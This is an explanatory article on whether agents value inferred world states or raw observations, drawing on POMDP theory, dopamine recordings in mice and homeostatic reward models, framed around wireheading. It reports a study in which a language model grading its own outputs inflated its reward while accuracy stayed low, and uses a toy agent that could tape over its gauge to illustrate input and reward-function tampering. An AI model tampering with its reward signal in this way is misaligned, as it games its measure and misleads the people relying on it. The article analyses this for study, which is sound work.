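# Value over inferred world states and value over raw observations: dopamine evidence and the wireheading argument

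## Observations, hidden states, beliefs, reward and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns which actions to choose by using the rewards that follow them. The agent can be a rat, a robot or a computer program. At each step it acts, the world changes, and it senses something, such as an image, a smell or a number on an input line. Over many steps it learns to predict which situations lead to reward and chooses its actions accordingly.

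The simplest versions of the theory assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation, but real agents seldom do. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places, and each place may call for a different action. The agent could base its predictions of reward on the view of the door or on where it infers it is.

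Neuroscientists care about the difference because they usually interpret brief dopamine responses as errors in the prediction of reward, so these responses are evidence of what information the brain uses to make its predictions. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems doing what people intend, worry that an agent could get more reward by corrupting its sensors than by doing its job. Some have argued that an agent has less reason to do this if it values inferred states. Small versions of the problem already exist. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let the language model Llama-3.1-8B grade its own summaries and used the grades as its reward. The reward climbed to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

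### A tank and a gauge

An agent manages a water tank that is either full or empty. It cannot look inside and has only a gauge, which reads "full" or "empty" and is right 90% of the time. The gauge reading is an *observation*, which is what reaches the agent's senses or input channel at one moment. Whether the tank is full is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that affects reward but that the agent does not directly observe.

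The owner values a full tank at 1 and an empty one at 0. The agent can either run the pump or tape a picture of the word "full" over the gauge. Running the pump fills the tank 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.2 in the same units. Taping over the gauge carries a penalty of 0.05 and does nothing to the water. Which action the agent prefers depends on parts of its design that haven't been specified yet.

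The standard form for problems like this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a transition rule T, an observation rule O and a reward function. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, such as 0.8 for an empty tank becoming full when the pump runs. O gives the probability of each observation in the resulting state, such as 0.9 for a full tank producing the reading "full".

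The observation rule can depend on the action as well as the state. Taping affects the gauge directly, while pumping affects it only through the water.

### Beliefs

An agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better it needs memory, and the compact form of that memory is the *belief state*: the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible hidden states, given its past observations and actions. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

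b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability that the action led to s′, across every state the world might have been in. The factor O weights this prediction by how likely the agent's observation would be if the world were in s′. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts from even odds and has done nothing to the tank, and the gauge reads "full". A full tank produces that reading with probability 0.9 and an empty one with probability 0.1, so the agent's belief that the tank is full becomes (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. If the gauge's errors are independent, a second "full" reading raises the belief to about 0.99, while an "empty" reading instead would return it to 0.5.

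An agent's beliefs can change a lot while its observations stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An agent that is equally likely to be in any of those three tries to move east. The move works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, unless a wall at either end of the row stops it. If the agent does not then see the goal, its beliefs for the four cells become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in the last cell.

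Keeping only the best guess, and not all the probabilities, discards useful information. Beliefs of 0.55 and 0.99 in "full" give the same best guess, but a second look at the gauge is likely to be worth much only at 0.55. Once the agent has the whole belief state, no further detail of the past would help it predict or choose.

This holds only when the agent's transition and observation rules are correct. If the gauge were right only 60% of the time, the warranted belief after one "full" reading would be 0.6, but an agent that assumed it was right 90% of the time would still arrive at 0.9. Practical agents also have to approximate. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which applies belief tracking to planning by language models, notes that no algorithm can solve such problems exactly in general when the horizon is infinite.

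### Reward, value and the prediction error

*Reward* is the number or signal, received at a given moment, that a learning agent treats as good or bad. *Value* is the total future reward that the agent predicts from its present situation. Most definitions multiply each future reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

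An agent that does not know its state can still compute a value, by averaging over the states it might be in:

V(b) = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

Suppose the agent will receive a reward of 1 at the end of the day if the tank is full and 0 if it is empty, and can do nothing in the meantime. Without discounting, the value of "full" is 1, the value of "empty" is 0, and the value of a belief of 0.9 that the tank is full is 0.9.

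The plain average is exact for an agent that follows a fixed plan. An agent that picks the best plan for each belief gets the highest of several such averages, and Kaelbling and colleagues show that the resulting value curve is convex. Value tends to be lower in the middle of the curve, where the agent is least sure of the state and so least able to choose a suitable action. Information can therefore be worth giving up some reward for, even when it brings no reward itself.

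Learning runs on the difference between what the agent predicted and what it then got. The *reward prediction error* is

δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b)

where r is the reward just received, b the belief before and b′ the belief after. In words, it is the reward received plus the newly predicted value, minus the value predicted before. At even odds the tank is worth 0.5 to the agent. A reading of "full" raises that to 0.9, so the error is +0.4 although no reward has arrived. If the day ends with a reward of 1, the error is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. If it ends with nothing, the error is −0.9. Since the tank will be full nine times in ten, these last two errors average out to zero, as they should when the predictions are right.

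When the errors do not average out, the agent revises its values. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, state that the agent divides each error among the possible states in proportion to the probability it assigns them. If the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the state is "full", nine tenths of the correction goes to the value of "full" and one tenth to the value of "empty".

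None of this requires the agent to store an explicit list of probabilities, or to be built to infer hidden states. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a running summary of past inputs, only to predict reward from a stream of observations. After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that computes beliefs by Bayes' rule. A linear readout of their activity recovered 61% of the variation in the correct beliefs on one task and 67% on another, up from 38% and 41% before training.

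### Three questions in one

"Does the agent value states or observations?" sounds like a single question. It runs together three, and an agent can answer each of them differently:

- From what does it compute its value predictions?
- From what does its reward come?
- What does it compare when it plans?

To make the value predictions in the formulas above, an agent can attach a value directly to the reading "full", or it can turn the reading into a belief about the tank and attach values to the tank's states. If the agent starts with even odds and takes a single reading, the two methods can give the same number. They give different numbers once earlier readings matter, because an agent that has seen "empty" five times and then "full" once should expect much less than one that has seen "full" six times.

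In textbook theory, the reward can come from the environment or from the agent. In one of Murphy's set-ups the environment sends the reward, and in another the agent computes it by comparing its internal state with a goal. For the tank, the owner could lift the lid each evening and give a reward based on what is there. A program could instead read the gauge and give a reward of 1 for "full", which would be an *observation-based reward*, one computed from what the agent observes. A *belief-based reward* is computed from the agent's belief state, so a belief of 0.9 that the tank is full would give a reward of 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues use this construction as a mathematical device and note that it looks odd, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that things are good. Their justification is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. A correct model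 makes the beliefs match the true odds, so the reward for believing equals the reward the agent should expect.

An agent can also use its beliefs to predict an observation-based reward. Here the agent assigns probability 0.9 to "full", and the program will take a fresh reading of the gauge this evening. A full tank will earn 1 with probability 0.9, and an empty one with probability 0.1, so the value of the belief is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This agent reasons about the water as carefully as any other, but it uses that reasoning to predict the gauge reading.

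Models of animal learning often combine value computed over inferred states with reward taken from observations. In the model that Hennig and colleagues use, the animal can observe an odour, a reward or nothing, so reward is one of the observations from which it infers the hidden state. The prediction error depends on both the value predictions, V, and the reward, r. Finding that the error changes with an animal's beliefs therefore shows what V depends on, but leaves open where r comes from.

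A planning agent has a *predictive model*, which infers hidden states and forecasts the results of actions. The agent uses the model to forecast the result of each action, then assigns each forecast a number. That number may be the reward signal the agent expects to receive, or it may be a *state-based utility*, a measure of how good an outcome is, computed from the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a utility of this kind, in which the agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model.

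*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on agent design, sorts planners by what they assign utility to. They can assign it to states of the environment, like an agent that wants as many paperclips in the universe as possible, or to observations, like one that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality. They can also assign it to their own internal states, like a machine that cares only about being happy, or to actions, like one that just wants to twitch. In the tank example, two planners could have the same gauge, beliefs and forecasts and still rank pumping and taping differently, because one scores the expected reading and the other the expected water level. Some agents do not plan and simply repeat actions that were rewarded. They choose using learned values, so this distinction does not apply to them.

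### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means raising one's own reward by acting on the reward mechanism or its inputs instead of achieving what the reward was meant to track. The word goes back to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse interference with the mechanism and interference with its inputs separately in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

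*Input tampering* means changing the information that a reward function receives, so that the information no longer reflects the world. *Reward-function tampering* means changing the rule or device that turns information into reward, or changing its output.

Taping a picture over the gauge is input tampering if reward depends on the gauge. The program that gives a reward of 1 for "full" still works as written, but the reading is false. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. If the tank agent instead rewrote the program to give 1 for every reading, it would be tampering with the reward function, and the gauge would stay accurate. Everitt and colleagues apply "wireheading" mainly to interference with the reward function or its output, whereas Africa and Ting apply it to manipulation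 of the measurement process.

Some ways of earning reward that the designer did not intend fall under neither kind. For example, the agent might fill the tank with sea water when the owner wanted drinking water. The gauge is accurate and the program is intact, but the agent is rewarded for water the owner can't drink. The owner rewarded the wrong thing, and a better specification would fix that. Africa and Ting argue that wireheading needs a different remedy, a design in which the agent does not control its own reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

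## What dopamine recordings show about the input to value

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire a brief burst when an animal gets more reward than it expected, and their firing dips when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Researchers usually interpret the size of this response as the reward prediction error, so they take a smaller response to the same reward to mean that the animal expected more. They can therefore infer the animal's value prediction from the response and ask what information went into it.

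Most experiments cannot show whether an animal attaches value to raw observations or to inferred states. When one odour always comes before the same reward, the animal would expect the same amount of reward in either case. Telling the two apart requires a task in which the same stimulus can indicate different states.

### A reward that might not come

In *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of a task. In both, a mouse smelled an odour, and any liquid reward came between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward came on every trial in one version and on 90% of trials in the other.

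Dopamine responses to the reward were smaller after longer delays when the reward was certain, but larger after longer delays when it was only 90% likely.

Belief states explain the difference. In the certain version, the mouse knows from the odour that a reward is coming, and waiting gives it no reason to doubt this. As the remaining wait gets shorter, the discounted value of the reward rises and its arrival is less surprising. In the 90% version, the hidden state is whether the trial has a reward at all, and every moment without one is evidence that it does not.

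Suppose the mouse has waited so long that 90% of the rewards that were ever going to come would have come by now. A rewarded trial still looks like this with probability 0.1, and an unrewarded trial always does. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the reward is still coming:

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.47

The belief that a reward will come starts at 0.9. If none has arrived, the belief is still about 0.82 at the time by which half of rewards would have come, and 0.08 at the time by which 99% would have. Without discounting, a reward of 1 produces an error of about 0.1 at the start of the window and 0.53 at the time by which 90% of rewards would have come.

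The recordings contradict a prediction of older dopamine models. These models attach value to the time since the odour, and they keep counting that time whether or not the reward has arrived. The value for "two seconds after the odour" therefore averages over trials in which the mouse has already had its drink. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, point out that the errors of such a model would simply follow the spread of delivery times in both versions of the task.

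These results do not rule out every learner that lacks beliefs, though. If a mouse timed its wait from the odour until the reward arrived, then with enough practice it could learn the average reward that follows each length of wait, such as 2.6 seconds without a reward. These averages would match the ones from Bayes' rule, because in this task the correct belief depends only on how long the mouse has waited. The opposite trends show that the value prediction depends on the reward not having arrived yet, but they do not show whether the brain infers a state or stores a value for each length of wait.

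### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 study helps with this because the researchers disrupted one brain region and looked at which parts of the pattern survived. They gave neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, an artificial receptor that quiets them when the mouse receives a particular drug. They did this on one side of the brain in eight mice, four for each version of the task, and gave the drug and salt water on alternate days. In a check on the method, the drug reduced the firing rate of more than 60% of the recorded prefrontal neurons by more than half.

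On salt-water days the opposite trends appeared again. The researchers also tested a simpler explanation for the rising trend. Animals judge long intervals less precisely than short ones, so a late reward might be more surprising just because it is late. When a reward followed a different odour, it always came after exactly 2.8 seconds. In the 90% version, this reward produced a smaller response than one that came 2.8 seconds after the odour with variable delays. The wait was the same in both cases, so its length cannot explain the difference.

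The drug removed the rising trend in the 90% version but didn't change the falling trend in the certain version. In the 90% version, 12 of 41 neurons responded less to later rewards on saline days, compared with 24 of 47 on drug days. The neurons' timing was evidently intact, since their firing still dipped at the usual moment when an expected reward didn't come.

Starkweather and colleagues then damaged a computer model in two ways. In one, they kept its clock and learned values but fixed its belief that a reward was coming at 100%. Its errors in the 90% version then fell over time, as they do when reward is certain. When 60% of the simulated runs had this damage, a share chosen to fit the data, the average was flat, like the recordings. In the other, they made the clock less precise. This flattened the trend in the certain version too and eliminated the dips for missing rewards, neither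 of which happened in the mice.

This is hard to explain with a single stored value for each length of wait. Such a learner has no separate estimate of whether the reward will come, so nothing could remove that estimate and leave the rest intact. The evidence is still fairly thin, with only four mice per version, partial silencing, and a shift in the neurons' trends that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). The drug also had no measurable effect on the mice's anticipatory licking, so the change in expectation suggested by the recordings did not show in behaviour.

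### One odour, two sizes of reward

Babayan and colleagues kept the timing fixed and varied the amount. They trained 11 mice with a single odour, which came before either 1 or 10 microlitres (µL) of sugar water. The amount stayed the same for a block of five trials and could then change. The same tone marked the start of both kinds of block, so the mouse had to taste the first reward to find out which kind it was in.

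After more than 20 days of training, the researchers began to use 2, 4, 6 or 8 µL in a few blocks. By the end, each mouse had completed nearly 4,000 trials with each trained amount and about 42 with each new one. The important measurement is the response on the second trial of a new block, when the mouse has tasted the new amount once and is about to get it again.

A mouse that attaches one value to the odour should expect the average of its past rewards, about 5.5 µL. A reward of 4 µL is then 1.5 µL less than expected, and a reward of 6 µL is 0.5 µL more. A mouse that believes there are two kinds of block, "small" (1 µL) and "large" (10 µL), will try to work out which kind it is in. If 4 µL on the first trial leaves it 90% sure that the block is "small", it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 µL on the next trial, so a second reward of 4 µL is 2.1 µL more than expected. If 6 µL on the first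 trial leaves it 80% sure that the block is "large", it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 µL. A second reward of 6 µL is then 2.2 µL less than expected, so the larger reward now produces the lower response.

The table extends this to the other amounts. The beliefs in it are illustrative.

| Reward (µL) | Error with one value of 5.5 | Belief in "small" | Expected amount | Error with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
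| 1 | −4.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.5 | 0.99 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.90 | 1.9 | +2.1 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0.20 | 8.2 | −2.2 |
| 8 | +2.5 | 0.01 | 9.9 | −1.9 |
| 10 | +4.5 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0 |

The single-value account still fails if the value changes after the first trial. If the mouse moves its expectation a fraction α of the way towards the amount it just received, its error on the second trial is (1 − α)(r − 5.5). The update makes the line flatter, but the error still rises with every increase in the reward.

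On the first trial, the dopamine response rose steadily with the amount, as both accounts predict, since the mouse has no evidence yet about the block. The neurons' responses also distinguished the new amounts, so a later mix-up between 4 µL and 1 µL would not be due to an inability to sense the difference. On the second trial, the response no longer rose steadily, and a curve with two bends fitted the responses better than a straight line.

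One sentence in the paper describes the second-trial responses as smaller for 2 and 4 µL than for 6 and 8 µL, the reverse of what the belief model predicts. This is probably an error, because the rest of the paper supports the model's prediction. The belief model reproduced the second-trial responses, which the single-value model could not do. Between the second and third trials, the mice's anticipatory licking also changed as predicted, increasing for the smaller new amounts and decreasing for the larger ones.

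The researchers fitted their models only to the dopamine responses, so licking also provided a separate test. The belief model's expectations matched the licking somewhat better than the single-value model's did (p = 0.032). The response to the odour itself did not favour either model. A belief model with a third kind of block, for the new amounts, did worse than the one with two, so the mice seem to have kept sorting the new blocks into the kinds they already knew.

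### Choosing between two ports

In these tasks the mouse only had to wait, but in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025), five mice chose between two ports. One port gave water on 75% of visits and the other never did. After a mouse had collected 7 to 23 rewards, the ports swapped roles without any signal. The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of the output of these neurons.

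The hidden state here is which port currently gives water. The correct port gives nothing on a quarter of visits, and the other port never gives water. Suppose a mouse is 90% sure that the left port is correct, goes there and gets nothing. Its belief in the left port falls to (0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.69. A second failure lowers it to 0.36, and the mouse should switch. If it then finds water on the right, it knows that the left port is now worthless without going back to check. A simple learner that stores one value per port updates only the port it has just visited, so its value for the left port still reflects only earlier visits there.

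The mice took about two and a half trials to switch to the new port. When they had recently found water at both ports, which happened only around a swap, they changed ports on about 21% of trials. A model that combines beliefs with learned values predicted 18%, and the simple learner predicted 43% because it kept returning to the old port.

The choices do not clearly favour Bayesian models, although Qü and colleagues summarise them as doing so. Both Bayesian models beat the simple learner, but so did several more elaborate models without explicit beliefs, such as one that lets the value of a neglected port fade and one that learns faster when outcomes become erratic. Four of the models without explicit beliefs scored slightly better on the choices than the Bayesian models did, but the differences were too small to show which model was best.

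The dopamine measurements distinguished between the models. The researchers used each model's prediction errors to predict dopamine release on held-out trials, and measured the improvement in log-likelihood over the simple learner. The improvement was 119 and 81 for the two Bayesian models, and 23 for the best of the others. After a run of rewards at one port, the dopamine response to the next reward shrank but did not vanish, which makes sense if the mouse always allows for the possibility that the ports have just swapped. When a mouse changed ports and found water, its dopamine response was larger if it had recently had more rewards at the port it left. Those rewards were evidence against the new port, so finding water there was more surprising.

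*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that state inference strongly influenced dopamine in a similar task. However, a good match between dopamine release and a model's prediction errors does not show that dopamine changed the animal's beliefs or choices. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a mouse task in which rewards guided choices without dopamine.

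### A cue that never came with reward

An animal can also infer value by combining two things it learned separately. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (2016), Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum first taught 14 rats that sound A led to sound B and that sound C led to sound D, with no reward. They then paired B with a reward and played D without one. Finally, they played A and C again.

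The rats went to the food cup more during A than during C, and the neurons the researchers identified as dopamine neurons also fired more to A. A had never been paired with reward, and it had been paired with B only before B was paired with reward. A learner that stores value from direct experience of reward would therefore have no value stored for A. The neurons also responded to C, perhaps because the rats had not heard it for days, but A and C differed only in what the cues paired with them later came to predict. Gershman explains the extra response to A with a Bayesian model, in which the animal holds probabilistic beliefs about how cues and outcomes relate. The rats could clearly hear which sound was playing, so the result concerns what a known cue leads to and adds little about how animals handle uncertainty about a hidden state.

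### Whether the responses are prediction errors

This reasoning depends on the usual interpretation of dopamine, which some neuroscientists dispute. Under a recent alternative theory called ANCCR, animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues that tend to precede it, and dopamine signals how strongly a cue and a reward are causally linked.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which the two views predict different results. Mice learned that an odour was followed by water 75% of the time. Some then received extra water without warning between these trials, while others received the same amount of extra water after a second odour. In both groups, the first odour was still followed by water 75% of the time.

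With unannounced water, the mice licked less in response to the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When the second odour announced the extra water, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell much less. Prediction errors can account for this, because the response to an odour reflects the jump in expected reward when it appears. A mouse that might get water at any moment already expects some reward before the odour, so the jump is smaller. ANCCR predicts about the same drop in both groups, because the first odour comes before the same share of the rewards in each. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none reproduced the results. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary, concludes that the study reaffirms the usual reading of dopamine as a prediction error.

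The experiment is better evidence for prediction errors than for beliefs, because a model that assigns a single value to the whole period between trials also roughly reproduces the pattern. In the belief model, the mouse becomes steadily more confident that the next trial is near. This model fits better at realistic discount rates and also explains why licking increases again late in the wait.

### What the brain may be keeping track of

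Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks on the odours and rewards alone, with no description of the task's hidden states, and these networks matched the dopamine data too. Hennig and colleagues had already found that such networks matched the data from both earlier experiments, with variable delays and with two reward sizes, including the odd responses to intermediate amounts. Hennig and colleagues call the evidence that animals use belief states "suggestive, although indirect", and that caution is reasonable because the networks match the data without explicitly computing beliefs.

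Such a network may also keep track of much less than a belief state contains. Hennig and colleagues' version of the delay task has 25 hidden states, counting each moment of waiting separately. Networks with only two units still predicted reward accurately, but the full set of beliefs was much harder to recover from their activity. These networks kept the parts of the past that helped predict reward and lost much of the rest. A brain that learned this way would not need to distinguish two states of the world that always lead to the same rewards.

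Such a learner would keep all the hidden states in these experiments: whether a drop of water was coming, how large the drops were in this block, and which port was giving reward. Babayan and colleagues acknowledge that reward prediction and belief are closely related in their task, because the amount of reward defines the state. A mouse that infers it is in a small-reward block has inferred something about the rewards it will taste. None of the experiments included a hidden fact that could matter to the mouse apart from the reward it would receive.

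### Beliefs can be wrong

A value computed from beliefs still depends on past observations. The experiments are evidence against a learner that uses only the current cue or the time since that cue. An animal that interprets its whole history through a model of the task will make better predictions, but it can still be misled when the model is wrong or someone tampers with the evidence.

Babayan and colleagues gave mice a block of 4 µL rewards, which matched neither kind of block the mice knew. The mice treated it as probably a "small" block, so they expected less than they were about to get. Their expectation would have been more accurate if they had assumed that the next reward would match the last one.

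The same thing can happen to the agent with the water tank. Suppose a stranger tapes the word "full" over the gauge while the tank is empty, and the agent trusts the gauge as much as before. Starting from even odds, three false readings leave it 99.9% sure the tank is full, and each one raises the value it predicts.

### What predicts reward and what counts as reward

The experiments with hidden states are evidence about the value terms in the prediction error, not the reward term. In each experiment, the reward was the liquid that the mouse did or did not get. The experiments don't show whether the brain computes that reward from the taste or from something it infers.

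Two versions of the tank agent show how hard it is to tell from the value terms what an agent is rewarded for. Both have the same beliefs about the water, but the first gets a reward of 1 if the owner lifts the lid and finds the tank full, and the second gets it if a new gauge reading is "full". If both give a probability of 0.5 that the tank is full, both predict a reward of 0.5, and receiving the reward produces an error of 0.5. If the probability is 0.9, the first agent predicts 0.9 and the second 0.82, so the reward produces errors of 0.1 and 0.18.

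The more strongly either agent believes that the tank is full, the smaller its prediction error when a reward arrives. A researcher who recorded these errors would correctly conclude that both agents compute value from an inferred state. But only the second agent would get a reward for taping over the gauge.

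## What the brain's reward is computed from

The drops of liquid in the dopamine experiments had a taste and also changed the body of the animal that swallowed them. The brain could compute reward from the taste or from the improvement in the body's condition, which is a hidden state like the water level in the tank. Taste and bodily effect normally occur together, so researchers separate them by using sweeteners that contain no usable energy and tubes that carry food or water past the mouth.

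### Reward as a shrinking need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's needs. The body has a set point, or ideal level, for each variable it regulates, such as temperature, blood sugar or water. *Drive*, written D(H), measures how far the body's present condition H is from those set points:

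D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how quickly drive grows with a deficit. If a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the amount of drive it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n > m > 1, the same food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With a single variable and exponents n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit. A mouthful that cuts the deficit from 10 to 6 then gives a reward of 64, and the next, which cuts it from 6 to 2, gives 32. Strong thirst also lowers the reward of food.

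Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward, and discounts later rewards, keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on where the body started and ended, so an animal that nearly starved along the way would get as much reward as one that ate promptly.

Recordings from macaque monkeys support the idea that a taste's value depends on the body's condition. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that respond to the taste of a food when the monkey is hungry and stop responding once it is full. Neurons in the primary taste area, an earlier stage of processing, keep responding.

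However, the response disappears only for the food the monkey has just eaten. In one monkey that had eaten its fill of banana, a neuron that receives input from this region no longer responded to banana but still responded to peanuts. A single energy deficit cannot explain this, because both foods supply energy. Needs for different nutrients might explain some of it. Rolls attributes it at least partly to connections that adapt as the same taste repeats. If so, reward also depends on what the animal has recently sensed.

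### A sweetener that pays every time

The body takes many minutes to absorb a meal, but dopamine neurons respond as soon as the animal tastes it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses the taste to estimate the meal's effect. If K̂ is the estimate and K the true effect, the reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body changes from H to H + K. This is close to a belief-based reward, although it uses a single best guess and not a set of probabilities. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable still holds if K̂ is right on average, but can fail if it is not.

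Suppose drive equals the size of the deficit, and an animal starts with a deficit of 10. A sip of sugar water tastes as if it will supply 4 units and does, so K̂ = K = 4. A sip of sweetener tastes the same but supplies nothing, so K̂ = 4 and K = 0.

| Sip | Reward from sugar | Deficit after sugar | Reward from sweetener | Deficit after sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
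| 3 | 0 | −2 (an excess) | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | −4 | −6 (an excess) | 4 | 10 |

The sugar's rewards can never add up to more than 10, because each one uses up part of the deficit. The sweetener leaves the deficit where it was, so it pays 4 every time and the total has no limit. Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' liking for saccharin in this way, as an overestimate of what the sweet taste will do for the body. (An artificial agent that could reset its own record of its needs would have a different way to collect reward without meeting them.)

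An animal that learns from the results should eventually stop being fooled by the sweetener. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that moves K̂ a fraction of the way towards K after each taste. If the fraction is one half, the reward from the sweetener falls from 4 to 2 to 1, and soon to almost nothing.

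They apply the model to rats that are short of sodium, which eagerly drink salty solutions they would otherwise avoid. The rats' dopamine response to salt depends on both the shortage and the taste, since a drug that blocks sodium channels on the tongue abolishes it. Rats that have never tried lithium chloride accept it as readily as ordinary salt, apparently because the two taste alike, even though lithium does not replace the missing sodium.

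The learning rule requires K as an input, and in the simulation the program supplies it. A real brain has to find out what a meal did to the body through its internal senses, so the rule works only as well as those senses do.

### Evidence that the mouth matters

An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for drinking water. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube directly into the stomach for the other.

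The first group soon switched to the yellow key, and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The second group never switched to it, although each peck would have relieved their thirst. If relief from thirst were the reward, both groups should have learned to peck the yellow key.

Water in the stomach still counted towards satiety. The animals stopped after the same total amount however researchers split the delivery between mouth and stomach. The model reproduces both findings because the reward depends on K̂, which is zero for water the animal cannot taste, while the deficit falls by the true K.

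Sweeteners provide evidence from the opposite case, taste without energy. Morin, Rodríguez-Durán and colleagues (2017) report in *Palatable Hyper-Caloric Foods Impact on Neuronal Plasticity* that the sweetener sucralose increases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens about as much as sucrose (table sugar) does.

### Evidence that the body matters

Mice without a working *trpm5* gene cannot taste sweetness. Morin and colleagues describe experiments in which such mice at first treated sugar water and plain water alike, but later preferred the sugar water as strongly as normal mice did. They could not have told the two apart by sweetness, so they must have learned from something that happened after they swallowed.

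Oliveira-Maia, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Intravascular Food Reward*, bypassed the mouth and gut by infusing glucose into rats' veins. They gave rats plain water on both sides of a box and noted which side each rat preferred. On some days the rat could drink only on its less favoured side, and its licks triggered the infusion. When 5% glucose went into the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, the share of drinking on that side rose from 17% to 69%. Bursts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also became more frequent. Saccharin infused into a neck vein had no significant effect on the rats' choices.

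This result is hard to fit with a reward that depends only on K̂ as estimated from sensations in the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin had taken it as a fact that food injected into a vein is not rewarding. But the rats were drinking water when the glucose arrived, so the experiment does not show that they would have worked for glucose with nothing in their mouths.

Normal mice with a free choice also end up favouring energy over sweetness. According to the review *Learning of food preferences*, mice offered glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K drank similar amounts of each at first, but strongly preferred glucose by the end of 48 hours. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) reports that silencing the pathway from gut to brain prevents this preference from forming but leaves the innate attraction to sweetness intact. The attraction to sweetness and the later preference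 for sugar therefore seem to depend on different signals.

How the later signal reaches the brain is less clear. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brain. But the review also lists several studies in which mice or rats still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the nerve's abdominal branches. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* states that sweeteners do not activate the gut–brain circuit for sugar, while recordings in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* show the vagus nerve responding to both. If both are right, the brain must tell sugar from sweetener by which of the nerve's fibres respond or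 how they respond.

Water also affects dopamine neurons after a delay. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone, 39% became active in a second wave. Salty water that dehydrates the body produced activity during licking but no second wave.

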